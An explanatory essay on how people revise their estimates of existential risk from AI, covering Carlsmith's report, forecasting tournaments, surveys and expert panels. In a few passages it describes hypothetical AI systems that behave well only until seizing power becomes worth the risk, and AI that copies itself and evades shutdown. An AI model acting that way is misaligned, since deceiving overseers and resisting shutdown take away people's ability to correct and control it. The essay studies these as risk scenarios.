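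A population of such people would raise their estimates with every impressive release, and a critic would conclude that the estimates could only go up. But their mistake would be that they were too complacent earlier, as in the sea-level example. Carlsmith also mentions a tendency in the other direction, that a feared capability can stop seeming frightening once a machine displays it in an ordinary setting.

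### His criticism of his own side

Carlsmith complains that some people worried about AI treat early signs of trouble as confirmation but remain just as confident when no trouble appears. He recalls overhearing a conversation in 2018 about "optimization daemons", goal-seeking processes that might arise unplanned inside a trained AI system. One of the worried people offered to accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort."

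Under that policy, an estimate could only ratchet upward, because finding a daemon in an experiment would raise it and a competent search that found nothing would leave it unchanged. Carlsmith calls the remark offhand but says that this is "not how it works". The remark is weak evidence about the field, since it comes from one unnamed person and Carlsmith reported it five years later. It does show that someone worried about AI risk held the attitude critics describe, and that a colleague objected to it.

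Carlsmith grants that some dangers may give little warning. He describes AI systems that behave well long after deployment because openly seizing power isn't yet worth the risk of being caught. Good behaviour from a system that might be doing this justifies only a small reduction in the risk estimate, but the charge of unfalsifiability applies only to people who make no reduction at all.

The 1/x limit also applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone who puts doom at 99.99% gives survival a 0.01% chance. Dropping to 99% would raise that chance a hundredfold, so she must now think it at most 1% likely that she will ever drop to 99% or lower. Carlsmith urges such people not to get attached to being doomers, because they could miss the development that saves their lives. He suspects that embarrassment, group loyalty and status do more to stop people changing their minds, in either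 direction, than respect for their old probabilities does.

### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the report and assign their own probabilities to its premises. Twelve of the public reviews give an overall figure. The highest was more than 77%, from Nate Soares of MIRI, and the lowest was 0.00002% (one in five million), from the philosopher David Thorstad. Five were above Carlsmith's original 5% and seven below, with a median just under 3%. Two of the five higher estimates, from Eli Lifland (30%) and Ben Levinstein (12%), were added only after Carlsmith had revised his own, and without them the median is 2%. His revision to more than 10% therefore moved him away from the typical reviewer, though twelve hand-picked reviewers are not a representative sample.

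The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked 21 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments, about the same premises. Carlsmith gives their combined answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). The table compares them with his own answers and those of Thorstad and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress.

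| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems possible and affordable | 65% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Safe versions much harder to build | 40% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
| Damage above $1 trillion | 65% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| Humanity loses power for good | 40% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
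| Product of the six | 5.1% | 44% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate stated | 5% | 65% | 0.00002% | 1% |

Kokotajlo and Thorstad almost agreed about whether the systems would be possible by 2070. Rapid AI progress therefore does little to settle their dispute, which is mostly about whether the systems would be hard to make safe and whether people could stop them. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much more optimistic about the rest. They also doubted that humanity permanently losing power would count as an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith regards as largely an ethical question.

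Kokotajlo's overall estimate is well above the product of his probabilities for the premises. He and Soares both worried about what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. If someone splits an event into many steps and hesitates to call any of them nearly certain, each extra step lowers the product, even when the steps would tend to happen together. Lifland makes a related complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thinks that asking how catastrophe might come about, instead of how humanity might reach lasting safety, may have biased the author, reviewers and readers towards low numbers.

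In an appendix, Carlsmith restates the argument with three premises and again gets about 5%. But he had set out to make the versions agree, and he admits that he was by then used to thinking about the argument in six steps. He also points out that a short argument can hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, which Carlsmith posted online in 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected that a 95% probability of humanity being fine seemed far too confident. He suspected that some people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, privately thought the risk was 25% or 70% but talked themselves down to between 1% and 10% to avoid looking like crackpots. He didn't claim to know whether Carlsmith had done this. Carlsmith replied that 5% might be too low or too high, and that people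 can also inflate a number for the sake of caution. If Bensinger was right about the habit, some later increases in risk estimates came from people admitting what they already believed.

### Thorstad's case that the estimates are inflated

Thorstad's tiny estimate comes mainly from the 0.1% he gave to the third premise. In his review he asked for a positive argument for instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would all seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He returned to this point in 2023 in his blog series "Exaggerating the Risks", where he separates two claims. The first is that nearly any agent could better achieve its goals if it had more power. Thorstad finds this close to trivial, since it is as true of toddlers and toads as of superhuman machines. The second is that the agent would actually try to disempower humanity. The report's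 argument depends on the second claim, and he thinks Carlsmith's evidence mostly supports the first.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) applies the objection to mathematical results meant to make power-seeking precise. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the leading defences of the thesis and concludes that none establishes a version strong enough to support the argument for existential risk.

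The distinction is a good one, but it does not justify a probability as low as 0.1%. If every defence of a thesis fails, a person can reasonably doubt it without being 99.9% sure that it is false. Carlsmith himself gave the third premise only 40%, partly because training that selects hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. Ben Garfinkel, a reviewer who was also sceptical of instrumental convergence as the report stated it, gave 15%. Thorstad's estimate is very sensitive to these probabilities. Raising the third and fifth premises to 5% each would make it about 500 times higher, but it would still be only about 0.01%, so he could concede a lot and still think that Carlsmith's figure is inflated.

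Carlsmith's other reply uses the 1/x limit. Someone who puts the risk at 0.00002% must think there is at most a 0.01% chance that she will ever see evidence that raises her estimate to 0.2%. That leaves almost no room for a worrying experiment or a change in expert opinion. By Carlsmith's account, Thorstad has since called his own number too generous and is not convinced that it makes sense to estimate AI risk at all. Carlsmith suspects that this doubt about method is their main disagreement. If Thorstad is right to doubt the method, the limit barely applies to him, and Carlsmith's 10% estimate is no better founded than his earlier 5%.

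### After the superforecasters

In the 2021 comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Bensinger had asked Carlsmith what evidence would raise his estimate. Carlsmith's answers included a forecast above 5% from people with an established record of predicting events and catastrophes of this kind decades ahead. As far as anyone knows, nobody has such a record. Superforecasters, who have proved themselves over much shorter periods, were perhaps the closest available group, and they estimated the risk at 1%.

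Carlsmith wrote in October 2023 that he had moved "somewhat" in their direction. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on such long-range questions. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he does. But he reasoned that if a higher figure from them would have raised his estimate, a lower one had to reduce it, and that the reduction should be modest because he would have predicted the lower figure. The worrier of 2018 rejected this symmetry. Carlsmith did not quantify the reduction, so his published figures show only the increase.

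## Forecasters whose estimates were recorded before and after debate

A study that recorded the same people's estimates before and after a debate would have captured Carlsmith's small reduction. Such studies include changes that nobody would write an essay about, as well as people whose estimates didn't change. The question is also the same both times, which rules out the false revisions that interviews can produce.

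The largest of these studies is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022. Some were superforecasters and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The institute gave them incentives to forecast accurately and to persuade each other.

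The AI experts and superforecasters didn't persuade each other much. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median expert finished with a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38%. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for every cause of extinction, but the gap was much wider for AI than for nuclear weapons or disease.

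Readers of the results blamed the format. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had barely heard the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other topics. One participant admitted that he had spent so long on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten smart people could think AI was hype, and that he wasn't ready to explain why he disagreed.

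### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time, in a format called adversarial collaboration. Opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Eleven participants, nine of them superforecasters, were sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected each to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of the concerned group.

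Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year.

Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's position. They also argued on an online forum, where moderators occasionally stepped in when the tone became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics also had extra reading about the dangers of AI and three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. If exposure to the arguments were enough to raise an estimate, the sceptics' estimates should have gone up a lot.

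| Estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Concerned, before | Concerned, after | Sceptical, before | Sceptical, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 25% | 20% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Mean | 28.4% | 23.8% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Lowest | 4% | 2.4% | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% |
| Highest | 65% | 55% | 3% | 2% |

In log-odds, the concerned median fell by 0.29 and the sceptical median rose by 0.18. These shifts are fairly similar in size, although in percentage points the first is 5 and the second is 0.02. The gap between the groups shrank by a fifth in percentage points but only by about 8% in log-odds.

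These numbers are weak evidence, because a single participant can shift the median of eleven answers. The sceptics' median rose slightly, but their mean fell by 0.08 percentage points. One person could account for that fall too, since a single sceptic going from 3% to 2% would lower the mean by 0.09 points.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the two groups stayed so far apart. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other group had written about itself. It also isn't unusual for opponents to finish an adversarial collaboration still disagreeing. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had been through one whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. The AI forecasters weren't especially stubborn by comparison,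 since 15 of the 22 changed their estimates for some reason other than a typing error, although the changes were small.

### Who moved, and why

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, five kept them the same and none raised them. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one corrected a typo and one made no change. The ratchet claim, taken literally, is therefore false of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates. If each of those six had been equally likely to move either way, all of them would have moved in the same direction about one time in 32. But they were following the same news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had moved independently.

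Three of the six attributed their change to politics. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than these participants had expected. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now looked more achievable. For the political news alone to justify such a large revision, it would have to be 3.5 times as likely in a world that avoids catastrophe as in one that doesn't. Another went from 25% to 20% and explained that the response had beaten expectations that were already fairly high. Under conservation of expected evidence, good news that someone half expected should produce only a small revision. The third moved from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about what the European Union and the United States might regulate.

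Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and one gave no reason. The third had come to think that AI was more likely to take over than to cause an existential catastrophe as the study defined it, and may not have become less worried. The study's definition would exclude a world in which machines permanently rule over several billion living people, but many people who state a p(doom) would include it.

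The three participants who cited politics lowered their estimates because other people had become more frightened of AI. None of the five who gave reasons mentioned how well GPT-4 behaved. A critic of the AI safety community could fairly object that these participants responded to the wrong kind of good news, since Barnett and colleagues complain that pessimists don't lower their estimates when language models behave well.

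The timing also favoured a fall. OpenAI released GPT-4 shortly before the study began, so anyone it alarmed had probably raised their estimate before first answering. The political reaction was still building during the eight weeks. If the institute had started in February, it might have recorded a rise followed by a fall, or just a rise.

Another possible cause is regression to the mean, in which people selected for extreme answers tend to give milder ones the next time, even if they have learned nothing. This effect should be small here because the institute collected both estimates in the table after selecting participants. It chose the sceptics by their 2022 forecasts and the concerned participants by the answers it expected from them.

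### What would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked people beforehand which events would raise or lower their estimates. They were looking for cruxes, which they defined as questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk by 2100. Nearly all of the questions would have answers by 2030. Participants and staff came up with about 250. Everyone then made quick forecasts on 33 of the most promising and spent about an hour on each of four that were worded more carefully.

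A useful crux has to be uncertain as well as important. An AI that killed a million people would alarm almost anyone, but a person who is sure that this won't happen by 2030 doesn't expect to learn much from waiting to see. The study's measure, called value of information, takes account of both. Write U for the catastrophe and C for the crux, and measure a person's uncertainty about something with probability p as

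H(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p)

This behaves much like the p(1−p) that Augenblick and Rabin use. The value of information is the amount of uncertainty about U that she should expect to lose by learning whether C is true:

H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U given C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U given not C))]

Dividing the result by H(P(U)) gives the share of her present uncertainty that the answer would remove.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the scale with a concerned participant who starts at 25%. She thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. Her estimates are consistent because the weighted average of the two outcomes, 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7, equals her starting 25%. Learning the answer would remove about 5% of her uncertainty, which is roughly what the median concerned participant could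 expect from their own best question. The median sceptic could expect to remove nearly 10%, but started with much less uncertainty.

Like the unbiased researcher whose estimate was 10% and who expected alarming news, this woman will probably be more worried in 2030 than she is now. Her estimate has an 80% chance of rising by 0.24 in log-odds and a 20% chance of falling by 1.62.

The table gives the groups' median answers for some of the real questions. Each median may come from a different person, so the numbers in a row may not average to the group's overall estimate.

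| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | If it happens | If not | Sceptics: chance | If it happens | If not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 32% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| A panel accepts a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 24% | 5% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Investment in AI falls | 12% | 10% | 26% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.11% |
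| Major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 17% | 5% | 1.00% | 0.02% |
| AI deliberately sways a democratic election | 2% | 20% | 21% | 0.3% | 1.00% | 0.10% |

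The concerned participants could name things that would reassure them a lot. If they had refused to lower their estimates on any evidence, the first three rows would show no drop. They also discounted one kind of bad news that critics accuse them of seizing on. They thought it 65% likely that by 2030 researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations in AI models of instrumental convergence, the thesis that Thorstad disputes. Their median estimate of catastrophe was 21% whether or not this happened. One participant explained that this is "not very difficult to demonstrate".

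However, the method has a weakness. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for each person's estimate if the event happened, but calculated the estimate for the case where it didn't from the person's other answers. This makes the answers obey conservation of expected evidence by construction. Suppose someone would become more worried if testers found an AI that could evade shutdown, but would privately refuse to become less worried if testers searched until 2030 and found nothing. The calculation would still give her a lower estimate in the second case. The study therefore could not have detected this attitude, which Carlsmith overheard in 2018.

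Once the questions resolve, researchers could go back to the same people and see whether those who promised to lower their estimates do so.

Some participants may never have had a settled view of what counts as bad news. The institute asked twice about AI causing deadly incidents of growing size by 2030. In the ten-minute version, the concerned group's median risk estimate was 37% given such incidents and 23% without them. In the version that people spent about an hour on, the incidents lowered the median to 17%. Small samples and changes in wording may explain some of this. People may also have thought first about how dangerous AI must be to cause such incidents, and then, with more time, about how strongly governments would clamp down afterward. If the same event can count as bad news after ten minutes and good news after an hour, the direction of someone's next revision is a poor guide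 to whether they are biased.

### Waiting for one's own side

Of the questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people who agreed with it would change their minds. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of the five alignment researchers in the first row of the table (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would halve their estimates. Learning the answer would remove 2.4% of the median concerned participant's uncertainty and none of the median sceptic's. The sceptics' question was whether superforecasters would change their minds, and learning the answer would remove 1.15% of the sceptics' uncertainty and 0.43% of the concerned group's.

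Rosenberg and colleagues can't tell whether this is deference or inference, but they think inference is more likely. If someone whose judgement you trust becomes much less worried, they have probably seen something that would reassure you too. Drawing that inference is sensible because nobody has time to follow the whole subject.

Deferring to colleagues could make a whole group slow to respond to new evidence. A researcher who is privately reassured by good results might see that her colleagues are as worried as ever and decide that she must be missing something. Her colleagues might look at her and conclude the same. Their estimates would stay high until somebody respected said openly that theirs had come down, and then perhaps everyone's would fall at once. The sceptics' answers have the same form, so they could be just as slow to respond to bad news. The concerned group wasn't asked what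 it would do if the five researchers became more worried, so the study can't show whether colleagues raise a person's estimate more easily than they lower it.

Apart from their peers, the two groups had few cruxes in common. The concerned participants mostly cared about whether anyone would solve alignment, while the sceptics cared about whether technologies able to kill everyone would exist and whether AI systems would really seek power. The best question for bringing the groups together was about evading shutdown, which testers such as METR, an organisation that looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, might answer. For the pair of opponents that the Forecasting Research Institute used as typical, an answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The institute had hoped for more, but notes that two people who disagree this much probably have no single question that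 would settle the matter, since if they had one they would already disagree less.

### An hour at Harvard

These forecasters had all thought about AI risk before anyone recorded their estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) suggests that newcomers behave differently. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience had a short turn at the end. People answered an anonymous poll before and after the event, choosing one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

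Of the 89 people whose two answers could be matched, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, an increase of 0.26 in log-odds. The hour-long event therefore moved this audience's mean further than eight weeks of work moved the sceptics' median. People also became more confident in their answers.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised | Unchanged | Lowered | Mean change, in points |
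|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

It's reasonable for the people who knew the subject best to move least, because they heard little that was new. The experts' decline comes from two people, and Kestin and Soares rightly treat it as weak evidence. Newcomers' estimates may have risen partly because they learned of dangers they had never considered, which needn't involve any bias.

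Before the talk, however, people who had heard a great deal about AI risk gave much the same estimates as people who had heard little. If these arguments raise a newcomer's estimate by 12 points and the effect lasts, people who had heard them years ago should have arrived with higher estimates. Perhaps they had also heard the counterarguments. Or the effect of a persuasive talk may wear off, and a poll taken minutes later measures it at its peak. Kestin and Soares did not poll people again a month later, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

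The audience was also far from typical. Its median estimate beforehand was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% in a 2023 survey of AI researchers that used a similar question. About 180 people attended, and 40 of those who answered the first poll didn't answer the second. If they left because they were unimpressed, the matched sample exaggerates the rise. Those who stayed had just heard Soares argue that AI could kill everyone, and some may have felt they were expected to give a higher number. They rated their own expertise, and only after the event. Soares was also one of the two people who analysed the results.

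Even if run perfectly, this study would test persuasion more than bias, because everyone in the room heard the same case and no matching audience heard an equally strong talk by an optimist. The question also told participants to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference, so political news of the kind that reassured three of the concerned forecasters in 2023 could hardly have lowered anyone's answer.

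### Faster progress than they expected

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The median expert had expected this in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035. Superforecasters had put the chance of it happening that early at 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%. Across this question and three standard tests of language models, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

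The institute found no evidence that the experts were also more reliable about extinction. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the experts did worse on other questions. They expected cheap green hydrogen and large-scale capture of carbon dioxide from the air to arrive sooner than the superforecasters did, and both technologies developed more slowly than either group predicted. Correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero.

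That comparison uses the risk estimates people gave in 2022, so it can't show whether anyone became more worried after being wrong about AI progress. Answers from the 2023 study suggest that many wouldn't have. Asked about AI solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, the sceptics gave a median estimate of catastrophe of 0.12% if this happened and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's median was lower if it happened, at 20% against 24%. Both groups already thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100, so their disagreement wasn't about whether such AI would arrive.

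For the sceptics, this lack of concern is hard to reconcile with their long-term forecasts. Their median probability of at least one very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years was 30%, not far below the concerned group's 40%. (These outcomes went beyond existential catastrophe and included the loss of half the population.) But the sceptics expected most of the harm to come much later. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. Someone whose low estimate for this century depends so heavily on timing should raise it when AI passes a milestone ten years early.

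A sceptic could reply that a medal in mathematics is little guide to how soon machines will be able to act on the physical world, which several of the group thought machines would need to do to cause great harm. That would justify raising an estimate only slightly, but not leaving it unchanged. The institute has since set up a panel that questions experts repeatedly, which is better suited to showing whether such surprises change their estimates.

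## Surveys and forecasts published more than once

The longest record of expert opinion on AI risk comes from surveys that ask different people the same questions each time. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It published the last survey only in September 2026, so its newest figures are almost two years old.

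### Four surveys of AI researchers

Respondents estimate when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will be feasible, which AI Impacts defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They also answer questions about disaster, and small differences in wording turn out to matter:

- The long-run question has them assume that HLMI will exist one day and divide 100% among five kinds of outcome. The worst is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".
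- The general question asks how likely it is that "future AI advances" will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".
- The control question covers the same disasters, but only where they result from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

The table gives the date by which respondents as a group saw a 50% chance of HLMI, and their median answers to the risk questions. The 2016 risk figure comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the results for 2022 and 2023, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives those for December 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents for each of the first three surveys.

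| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | Long-run question | General question | Control question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% | – | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | – | 10% | – |

Researchers answered the long-run question in both 2016 and 2022, and the median was 5% each time. The 10% from 2022 was for the control question, so comparing it with the 5% from 2016 would wrongly suggest that the field had become twice as worried.

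The answers to the control question are also odd because they were higher than the answers to the general one in both years, with a mean of 19.4% against 16.2% in 2023. They should be lower, since losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random and nobody saw both, so no individual was inconsistent. Perhaps naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. Switching between two questions in the same survey can change the median by as much as anything that has happened since 2016.

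Other wording changes have larger effects. Grace and colleagues cite research in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the graduates first saw example odds for unlikely events. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that in a different survey, only 3% of researchers said they were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about disinformation, so the 3% figure is not evidence that concern has fallen.

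### The rise in December 2024

The median answer to the general question in the AI Impacts survey rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024. A change of question doesn't explain the rise, because AI Impacts keeps its wording almost identical from one survey to the next.

However, the median exaggerates how much opinion changed. The 2023 survey had three versions of the question, including one AI Impacts had added that was limited to the next 100 years. The share of respondents who answered 10% or higher was 51.4% for the control version and 41.2% for one of the others. For the remaining version it must have been below half, because the median was 5%. Weighted by the number of people who answered each version, the overall share was between 44% and 48%. In December 2024 it was 51%, according to Portfolio, an increase of only about three to seven percentage points. Because people like round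 numbers, a shift this small can move a median straight from 5% to 10%.

The mean answer to the general question rose less, from 16.2% to 18.3%, which is 0.15 in log-odds compared with 0.75 for the median. If about half the sample answered this version, as in 2023, the rise in the mean is about twice the typical sampling error, so it is probably real, though small. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports the spread around the December 2024 median, with a quarter of researchers at 1% or below and another quarter at 25% or above.

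Concern about more ordinary harms didn't rise in the same period. The share of researchers who thought AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern fell from 86% to 83%, and the share for large-scale manipulation of public opinion fell from 79% to 77%. These falls are small, but the shares should have risen if researchers had simply become more pessimistic about everything.

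The changes between the 2022 and 2023 surveys are harder to reconcile with the idea that risk estimates rise more readily than they fall. In that time, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and hundreds of prominent people signed public warnings about AI. Researchers brought their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) forward by 13 years. Yet the median answers to all the repeated risk questions stayed the same, and the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The share of researchers who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

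Most of these respondents don't work on AI safety, so their answers aren't evidence of how AI safety researchers revise their estimates. They are closer to the detached comparison group a critic needs. This group's median wasn't moving when Carlsmith raised his estimate in May 2022, which makes it less likely that AI news alone justified his revision.

### Different people each time

None of this shows that any researcher changed her mind. Suppose that 70% of the respondents in December 2024 held the views of the 2023 sample, with a mean of 16.2%, and the other 30% were newcomers to the field with a mean of 23.2%. The overall mean would be 18.3%, the reported figure, even if nobody had revised an estimate. A flat median can also hide revisions. In 2023, some researchers may have raised their estimates because GPT-4 alarmed them while others lowered theirs because it seemed helpful and polite,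 leaving the median unchanged.

The sample also changed. For the first two surveys, AI Impacts wrote to people who had published at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. Respondents from the original two conferences gave answers very similar to those of the whole group, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the 2023 results. More recently, leading AI companies have been publishing less at these venues, so their researchers are probably underrepresented, and it isn't clear whether that raises or lowers the estimates.

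The usual criticism is about who replies. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the suspicion that the 2023 survey leaned towards an alarmist view. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives some reason to take this seriously, because the AI experts it surveyed who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. If experts who know more about AI safety are more likely to reply, the survey's estimate of risk will be too high.

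AI Impacts' *FAQ* has a reasonable reply to the concern about selection bias. The invitation describes the topic only as the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts pays people to take part. About 95% of those who start the survey finish it, so few can be quitting over the extinction questions. In 2023, only 10.3% said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. Among those who had thought about it little or very little, the median risk estimate was still 5%. Some of the bias that AI Impacts did find would make the estimates too low, because researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply and gave higher median estimates.

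That reply is about the level of the estimates. A constant upward bias makes every survey's estimate too high but doesn't create a trend. For the ratchet claim, it matters whether the bias grew. The response rate was somewhat above 15% in 2016 and 15% in 2023. In December 2024, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies (10%), of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake.

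That drop could account for much of the recent rise. In 2023, 15 of every 100 people AI Impacts contacted replied, and about 7 of those 15 put the risk at 10% or higher. If opinion in the field stayed the same but the next survey lost two of those seven and three of the other eight, five of the ten remaining respondents would put the risk at 10% or higher. Their share would have risen from 47% to 50%, which is about where the median jumps from 5% to 10%. There is no evidence that this happened, but a slight difference in who stopped replying would be enough.

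### A panel of the same experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids this problem by surveying the same experts repeatedly. It also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. So far its clearest results are about AI progress. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a wave that opened on 20 April 2026. Respondents forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

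In the 2022 persuasion tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. On this question, they now expect faster progress than the experts. The people and questions differ from those in the tournament, so this is only a hint that superforecasters learned from being wrong. If so, they revised in the direction that people worried about AI would call bad news.

The same wave begins a better test. When it opened, the best AI model could manage tasks of about 1.5 hours at that success rate. Experts expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, towards the end of the wave, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its measurements. Most comparisons between waves will span a surprise like this, so the institute can compare each person's forecasts before and after it. If it also asks about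 catastrophe in those waves, it can see whether people who shorten their timelines raise their risk estimates, and whether people who lengthen their timelines lower their estimates.

According to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, the panel was asked in late spring 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. The 2022 tournament used the same threshold but had different participants. A single answer from each panellist provides only a baseline, so the panel would have to be asked again to detect any revision.

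The institute asked experts on the panel what share of the panel would later say that the world in 2030 most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first reported as though it were a probability. It corrected the report after critics objected, according to a commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. An expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. Comparing the uncorrected figure with a later probability estimate would therefore show an apparent revision even if no expert had changed her mind.

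### Toby Ord's second look

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that each of several dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. In 2024 he reviewed four of these dangers in *The Precipice Revisited*. Because Ord was reviewing his own estimates, his review has none of the sampling problems of a survey.

| Danger | Estimate in 2020 | Change by February 2024 | Main reasons |
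|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down | The worst emissions path now looks unlikely, and so does extreme warming from a given amount of carbon |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up | War in Ukraine, an arms treaty close to expiry, and a collapse in funding for arms-control work |
| Pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed | Poor handling of Covid and easier access to dangerous biology, but much faster vaccines and better ways to detect and filter out germs |
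| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed | A race between the largest companies, but much more interest from governments; language models cut both ways |

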